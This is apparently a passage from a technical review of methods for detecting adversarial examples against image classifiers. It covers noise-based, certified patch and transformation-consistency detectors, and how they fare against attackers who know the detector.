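Consider an image with n pixel values at a distance ε from a flat decision boundary. Add noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius δ, where δ is larger than ε. The probability that the noisy image crosses the boundary is at most

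½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 dimensions. If random noise can be ten times as long as the smallest successful attack, the probability that it crosses the boundary is at most about one in ten million. This is because most random directions in that many dimensions run almost parallel to the boundary, while an attacker can choose a direction that leads straight to it.

Sutton and colleagues conclude that random noise is "very unlikely" to move an adversarial image out of its region and restore the correct label. The region is a tiny share of the ball around the clean image, but at least half of any ball around the adversarial image is on the wrong side of a flat boundary. The formula also applies to this second ball, with ε as the distance the attack has gone past the boundary.

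In this model, an adversarial image is exactly as stable under noise as the clean image if it is as far past the boundary as the clean image was in front of it. It is less stable if it is closer to the boundary than that, and more stable if it is farther away. A flat boundary therefore produces a gap in stability for some attacks and a reversed gap for others.

The bound also becomes exponentially small only if the total length of the noise stays fixed as the number of pixel values, n, grows. If the noise instead has a fixed standard deviation σ in each pixel value, its length is about σ√n, and the bound approaches ½ · e^(−ε²/2σ²), which doesn't depend on n. This is why, in Huang and colleagues' earlier calculation, 50 noisy copies can be enough to detect an adversarial image close to the boundary.

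Real networks don't fit the flat model well. Sutton and colleagues trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, then added 2,000 random perturbations to each image they had successfully attacked. With perturbations up to ten times as long as the smallest attack they had found, about 41% of test images in a typical class pair changed label at least once. The formula allows at most 0.02%. Either the boundaries are curved, or they are closer to the images than the attacks showed.

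To study whole classes of images, Sutton and colleagues use a fuller model, which makes several assumptions:

- Each class occupies a ball in a space with very many dimensions, and its images don't concentrate too much in any part of it.
- The boundary is a flat plane halfway between the centres of the two balls.
- Typical images are at some fixed distance from the boundary.
- The noise has a random direction that doesn't depend on the image, and its length doesn't grow with the number of dimensions.

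They prove that the classifier is then almost always right, that almost every image is vulnerable to a small attack, and that random noise almost never changes the label. A more general version of the result covers any data distribution and a gently warped boundary, but its bounds include probabilities that someone would still have to show are small for real images.

The fixed distance from the boundary is essential. Sutton and colleagues also analyse two classes that fill half-balls touching along their flat faces. There, noise of radius 1 changes at least 12% of labels in the limit of many dimensions.

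These theorems don't cover horizontal flips. A flip moves each image to one particular point, in a direction that depends on the image and usually much further than an attack would. The adversarial share of a ball doesn't determine which side of the boundary one chosen point is on. With the averaged classifier, the mirror image of an adversarial image always gets the same wrong label, however small the adversarial region is. Sutton and colleagues infer that random noise affects classifiers very differently from natural changes to an image.

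### Robust detection implies robust classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Florian Tramèr, 2022) shows how much a strong detection guarantee would imply. Suppose a classifier with a detector accepts a clean image x and labels it correctly, and the detector flags every image within distance ε of x that the classifier gets wrong.

This system can be turned into a robust classifier for attacks of half that size. Given an input u, the new classifier searches for any accepted image within ε/2 of u and returns that image's label. If an attacker made u by changing x by at most ε/2, the search will succeed because x is in range. Any accepted image the search finds is within ε of x, so the returned label is correct.

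A system that reliably detected attacks with a budget of 8/255 would therefore yield a classifier that resists attacks with a budget of 4/255, on the same share of images. The search would take far too long for this to be a usable defence, but proving the full guarantee for a variation-based detector would also prove that a robust classifier exists. The argument doesn't apply to detectors that catch only particular attacks.

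A similar argument works in the other direction, from a robust classifier to a detector. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label to every image within ε/2 of x. A detector that flags any input with a differently labelled image within ε/2 would then accept x. If an attacker moved x by up to ε and got a wrong label, the point halfway between the two images would be within ε/2 of both and would still have the correct label, so the detector would flag the attack. This is in effect a variation-based detector that checks every small change instead of one flip. Its guarantee requires a robust classifier and an exhaustive search.

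### Attacks confined to a patch

A full guarantee is possible against patch attacks in which the attacker can freely change one small square of the image but nothing else, as with a sticker on a road sign. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes detectors that compare an image with masked copies of it.

The operator chooses a maximum patch size and a set of masks such that any patch up to that size, in any position, fits completely under at least one mask. The proof depends on the masked copy of the image in which the patch is hidden. Because the mask removes everything the attacker changed, that copy is identical to the clean image under the same mask.

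Suppose the classifier labels every masked copy of a clean cat photo as a cat. An attacker then adds a patch that changes the photo's label to dog. The copy that hides the patch is still labelled cat, so the labels differ and the detector flags the photo. This works for every patch up to the chosen size, even if the attacker knows exactly how the detector works.

The weakness is the requirement that every masked copy of the clean image gets the correct label. Among 8,751 ImageNet images that the classifier got wrong, Zhou and colleagues found only one that met this requirement. When they used a patch 32 pixels wide to attack images that didn't meet it, they could remove the disagreement for almost all of them on ImageNet and for more than a quarter on a set of German traffic signs.

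Their own detector, HiCert, also uses the classifier's confidence. It flags an image if any masked copy has a different label from the image or a confidence below a threshold τ. The guarantee covers a clean image if every wrongly labelled masked copy has a confidence below τ.

For example, let τ be 0.8 and suppose that eight masked copies of the cat photo are labelled cat and the ninth is labelled dog with a confidence of 0.6. The attacker puts the patch where the ninth mask will hide it, and makes the model label the whole image and the other eight copies dog. The labels now agree, but the ninth copy is unchanged, so its confidence is still below τ and HiCert flags the image.

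HiCert would also flag the clean photo in this example, because one of its copies disagrees with the rest. The theorem guarantees detection but doesn't limit false alarms. Raising τ extends the guarantee to more images and causes more alarms, until at τ = 1 the detector flags everything. Certified accuracy leaves out images without a guarantee. Zhou and colleagues report that on ImageNet, with patches covering 2% of the image, it was 9.1 percentage points below clean accuracy for an earlier method and 0.1 points below for HiCert.

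The proof doesn't extend to flips, because a flipped copy still contains all of the attacker's changes. It also doesn't extend to attacks that change every pixel, because any copy that leaves part of the picture visible still contains some of those changes.

### A claim of provable detection

Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) claim a much broader guarantee in *Provable Adversarial Detection*. They write that adversarial images create "unavoidable geometric inconsistencies" between two ways of representing an image, and that their theory is, to their knowledge, the first of its kind. Certified patch detectors already had guarantees, so the theory can be the first only of a narrower kind.

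One representation is the network's embedding. The other comes from rounding each pixel value to a prime number. For example, the detector turns a value of 0.38 into 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, and a secret bit for that pixel determines whether the value becomes 0.37 or 0.41. The detector finds the image's nearest neighbours in both representations and compares the two groups with the Gromov-Wasserstein distance. This distance compares the spacing of points within each group, so the groups can be in different spaces.

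Kaul and colleagues reason that a very small attack disappears in the rounding but still moves the embedding, while a larger attack changes both representations. They conclude that the two diverge in either case. This doesn't follow for the larger attack, because both representations can change and still match.

The main theorems don't close this gap. For clean images, they give an upper limit on the squared distance between the two groups of K neighbours:

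4 · (1 − 1/K) · (U₁ + U₂)²,

where U₁ and U₂ are upper limits on how far the neighbours are from the image in each representation. For adversarial images, the lower limit is

2θ(1 − θ) · (g − D)²,

or zero if g is smaller than D. Here, g is the gap in the embedding between an inner and an outer group of neighbours, θ is the share in the outer group, and D is the largest distance between any two neighbours in the prime representation.

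These limits guarantee that adversarial images score higher only if the second limit exceeds the first. With ten neighbours and θ = 0.5, the most favourable value, g would have to exceed D by about 2.7 times the sum of U₁ and U₂. The definition of an adversarial image doesn't require g to be that large. Kaul and colleagues report a g of 3.567 in one illustration, but this doesn't show that g is large for every attack.

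The theorem that combines the limits shows that the clean and adversarial distances differ by at least max(τ₁, τ₂, 0), where τ₁ and τ₂ are the amounts by which each kind of image's lower limit exceeds the other's upper limit. If neither lower limit exceeds the other kind's upper limit, this minimum is zero and the theorem gives no information about the difference. The theorem also doesn't establish which distance is larger. Kaul and colleagues' guarantee of few detection errors applies only when the minimum is positive.

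The result about rounding also contains a mistake. Under this result, a pixel's rounded value doesn't change if the attacker moves the pixel by no more than its distance to the nearest prime, which for 0.38 is 0.01. But if the attacker lowers 0.38 by 0.005, the detector drops the extra digits and gets 37, which is already prime. If the secret bit is set to round up, the rounded value changes from 0.41 to 0.37. A smaller limit would fix the mistake, which matters little because most attacks exceed the limit anyway.

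The theory also describes a simpler detector than the one Kaul and colleagues tested. Their proofs cover a detector that compares an image with its nearby neighbours and applies a single threshold. The tested detector also compares the image with cluster centres from the whole dataset, and it gives six measurements to a trained classifier. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 95% or higher for 12 of 13 attacks and about 85.7% for the other, Gaussian blur. Kaul and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are local and depend on an assumption about how the embedding responds to small changes.

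## Results when the attacker knows the detector

Detectors that use flips, rotations or shifts have no guarantee, so researchers have to test them against attackers who know the detector. Four teams whose detectors appear in earlier sections tested their own detectors this way. Kalita and Singh note that detectors that look convincing against fixed attacks often fail once the attacker knows about them, and that independent evaluations have repeatedly overturned early claims.

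### Random rotation angles

Tian and colleagues' detector, which uses 45 transformed versions of each image, caught nearly 99% of Carlini-Wagner images from attackers who did not know about it. With fixed transformations, it caught almost none from attackers who knew how it worked.

Tian and colleagues then made the rotations unpredictable. For example, the detector picks a new angle between 10 and 20 degrees each time it checks an MNIST image, instead of always using 15 degrees. This slightly lowered detection of oblivious attacks but greatly improved detection of attacks by people who knew the detector. On MNIST at κ = 0, it caught 85% of images from detector-aware attackers and 96% of those from oblivious attackers. The detection rates of two earlier trained detectors that don't use transformed copies fell from 99% to zero when the attacker knew the detector. Tian and colleagues reported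 an overall detection rate of around 70% against detector-aware attackers.

For each detector and confidence level, Tian and colleagues made 400 images from MNIST and 100 from CIFAR-10. The samples were small because each detector-aware image took about 75 seconds to make on a laptop, compared with 4 seconds for an oblivious one. With 100 images, a detection rate of 70% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

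When the attacker knew the exact angles the detector would use, detection fell back to zero. The detector therefore provides protection because the attacker can't predict the angles, not because adversarial images that pass the test are hard to make. The protection also requires the classifier's output to differ between rotations of, say, 12 and 17 degrees, so it may be weaker for a classifier that is more invariant to rotation.

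Random angles also make the verdict on an image depend partly on chance. If the detector flags an adversarial image 70% of the time, independently at each check, an attacker who can submit it five times has an 83% chance of getting it through at least once. An operator using random angles therefore has to act on the first flag, for example by blocking the account.

### Larger changes at a lower softmax temperature

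Bahat and colleagues tested their single-threshold detector on ImageNet against targeted Carlini-Wagner attacks, with the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate. Attackers who did not know about the detector got 2% of their images past the flip test. The table shows the results for attackers who knew the detector, including its softmax temperature.

| Transformation | Temperature | Attacks that passed | Average L2 change per pixel | Average L∞ change |
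|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom, × 1.03 | 1 | 97% | 1.71 | 20.2 |
| Horizontal flip | 1 | 100% | 1.64 | 18.5 |
| Small shift | 1 | 93% | 1.20 | 16.3 |
| Zoom, × 1.03 | 0.16 | 55% | 6.84 | 47.5 |
| Horizontal flip | 0.12 | 53% | 7.54 | 51.5 |
| Small shift | 0.15 | 84% | 4.17 | 31.8 |

Both measures of change use the 0-to-255 scale and are averages over 250 images. The L2 figures are averages per pixel, so they can't be compared with the whole-image L2 distances in earlier sections. For oblivious attacks, the corresponding figures were 0.75 and 12.4.

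At the normal temperature, nearly every attack evaded the detector. The attacker had to change the image roughly twice as much, but Bahat and colleagues say that people still wouldn't notice. These results show that simplicity alone gives little protection, although they had suggested that a simple detector is harder to evade than a trained network because it has fewer weaknesses to exploit.

Lowering the temperature helped much more. The flip test then stopped 47% of attacks, and those that passed had to change the image about ten times as much, in L2 distance, as an oblivious attack. Bahat and colleagues describe changes of this size as visible to the naked eye. The shift test improved much less, and 84% of attacks still passed it.

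Untargeted attacks needed an average L2 change of only 1.4 and an L∞ change of 19.5. Bahat and colleagues say that people would not easily see these changes either. They consider untargeted attacks on ImageNet less interesting because the dataset has many similar classes, such as breeds of dog. That is reasonable if the attack only changes the label from one breed of terrier to another. But almost any wrong label for a road sign could cause harm, so the untargeted attack is the relevant one there because it needs smaller changes.

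### Changing the label and passing the test together

An attacker who knows the detector has to make the model give a wrong label and also keep its output stable under rotation, flip and shift. Kalita and Singh found that these two aims conflicted. They tested their consistency score on four CIFAR-10 networks, varying how heavily the attack weighted stability.

| Budget | Emphasis on stability | Attacks that changed the label | Detection AUROC |
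|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | None | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | Moderate | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | Heavy | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | None | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | Moderate | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | Heavy | 9% | 0.05 |

The AUROC of 0.09 means that attacked images usually looked more stable than clean ones. This score probably overstates the detector's failure. It appears to include failed attacks, and 94% of the attacks at that setting didn't change the label, so most of the images the detector missed were harmless.

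The moderate setting, a budget of 4/255, is more worrying for an operator because most attacks still changed the label and detection was only somewhat better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.67. If the scores of clean and attacked images followed normal distributions with equal variance, the detector would catch about 15% of attacked images at a 5% false positive rate.

Consistency was still useful for telling correct predictions from wrong ones among attacked images, with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.87 at every setting. The AUROC for the highest class probability never exceeded 0.50. This supports the idea that a model's output tends to be less stable on images it mislabels. However, a deployed system can't limit the comparison to attacked images, because it doesn't know which ones they are.

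Kalita and Singh tested only one kind of detector-aware attack. They say other attacks might avoid the conflict, and they don't claim their method is robust. They also didn't report detector-aware results for embedding displacement, which detected oblivious attacks better than consistency did.

Gursoy and Mansard found no such protection when they tested TriScore, which combines a flip-and-crop comparison with two other scores. They measured joint success, the share of images that the classifier gets wrong and the detector misses. They used 2,000 ImageNet images per network, a perturbation budget of 4/255 and a 5% false positive rate. They tried five detector-aware settings, which differed in how much weight the attacker gave to evading the detector.

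| Network | Joint success, oblivious | Detector-aware, best setting for the attacker | Detector-aware, worst setting for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 24.2% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 14.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 86.5% | 20.2% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 99.3% | 21.6% |

At its best setting, the attack changed the label of at least 99.7% of the images that each network had classified correctly, and 85% to 99% of the attacked images also evaded the detector, TriScore.

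Oblivious attacks had their lowest joint success on Swin-T, but detector-aware attacks had their highest there. An operator who chose a network by its results against oblivious attacks would have picked the one that did worst against detector-aware attacks.

Gursoy and Mansard found that an attacker who knows all three of TriScore's signals can usually satisfy them at once, although they had argued that this would be harder than satisfying one. They state that TriScore is not robust to this attack. The same images also evaded five standard detectors at least 99% of the time at a 5% false positive rate, even though the attack had not targeted those detectors. Adding one of them as a second check would therefore have caught almost none of the images.

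Several differences could explain why the conflict was strong in one study and weak in the other. Kalita and Singh used small CIFAR-10 images and six mild transformations, none of them a flip or a crop. ImageNet images have about 49 times as many values for an attacker to change, and many more wrong classes. The attack's settings may matter just as much. Too much emphasis on evasion cut joint success against TriScore on ResNet-50 from 96% to 24%. Kalita and Singh tried only two detector-aware settings, so a setting between them, or below the moderate one, might have worked better for the attacker. Doubling the budget raised the share of changed labels at the heavy setting only from 6% to 9%, which suggests that the setting limited the attack.

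### Whether a higher cost counts as a defence

Bahat and colleagues consider a detector successful if it forces attackers to make changes that people can see, even if it doesn't stop the attack. They point out that an attacker can get past any detector by replacing the image with an ordinary photo from another class, but a person would easily notice the replacement.

This argument is strong when someone looks at the images. If a clerk checks each photo attached to an insurance claim, visible distortion could prompt a closer look. The argument is weaker for a car's camera or an automatic content filter, because the system may act before anyone sees the image. Bahat and colleagues show a few examples of the visible changes but don't report a test with viewers, so it is unclear how often people would notice them.

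Tian and colleagues argue that making an attack harder is not the same as defending against it. An attacker who knew their detector needed an average L2 change of 2.55 at the lowest confidence level instead of 1.94, an increase of 31.5%. At κ = 20, the average rose by 133%, from 3.29 to 7.64. They present these increases as an effect of the fixed detector, which caught almost none of the attacks. But they list the same 2.55 for the version with random angles, so it isn't clear which version the figures describe. If they describe the fixed detector, attackers had to change the images more but still nearly always avoided detection.

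The average size of the change an attack needs can also make a detector look stronger than it is. An attacker who can choose which image to alter will pick an easy one, and may need only one success. The measured size also applies only to the attack that was tested, and a better attack might need a smaller change.

The extra computing time is an even weaker defence. Tian and colleagues took about 19 times as long to make a detector-aware image as an oblivious one, largely because their detector runs the classifier 45 times. At 75 seconds each, 10,000 detector-aware images would take almost nine days on their laptop, compared with 11 hours for oblivious ones. That might discourage a mass attack, but not someone who needs a single image. The operator also has to run the classifier 45 times on every incoming image.

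Forcing attackers to make larger changes to an image protects a system only when those changes exceed a limit the attackers really face. For example, if reviewers reliably notice L∞ changes above 30, a detector that forces every attack above 30 is a real defence, but raising the average from 12 to 18 is not enough. The useful figure is the share of attacks that succeed within the limit.

### What a convincing evaluation reports

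Joint success, the share of images for which the attack both changes the label and evades the detector, is the most important figure because separate rates can be misleading. If an attack changes the label of half the images and evades the detector on half, joint success is 50% when the two halves are the same images and zero when they don't overlap. Kalita and Singh report label changes and AUROC separately, so joint success at their moderate setting could be anywhere from zero to 70% at a budget of 4/255.

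Joint success also depends on the detector's false positive rate. The 100% pass rate against the flip test was measured at a 1% false positive rate and the 96% joint success against TriScore at 5%, so these results don't show which detector is stronger. For a detector that uses random transformations, an evaluation should also report the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in several attempts.

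Readers also need to know how much the attacker was allowed to change the image. An attack that succeeds with an invisible change is a greater threat than one that has to visibly damage the image, and the average size of the change doesn't show how many attacks stay below a given limit.

| Study | Joint success | False positive rate | Size of the change | Detector-aware attacks with figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
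| Tian and colleagues | Separate rates | Not fixed in advance | Average only | Carlini-Wagner |
| Bahat and colleagues | Yes, for targeted attacks | 1% | Averages only | Carlini-Wagner |
| Kalita and Singh | Separate figures | Not fixed | 4/255 and 8/255 | PGD, two settings |
| Gursoy and Mansard | Yes | 5% | 4/255 | PGD, five settings |

Gursoy and Mansard's report is the closest to complete. They also checked that the version of TriScore they attacked gave clean images the same scores as the version they would deploy. Without that check, an attack might succeed or fail because of a difference between the two versions.

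None of the four studies gives figures for more than one basic type of detector-aware attack. One successful attack is enough to show that TriScore can fail at a budget of 4/255, but the favourable results, the 70% detection rate with random angles and the 6% of changed labels in Kalita and Singh's test, might not hold against a different attack.
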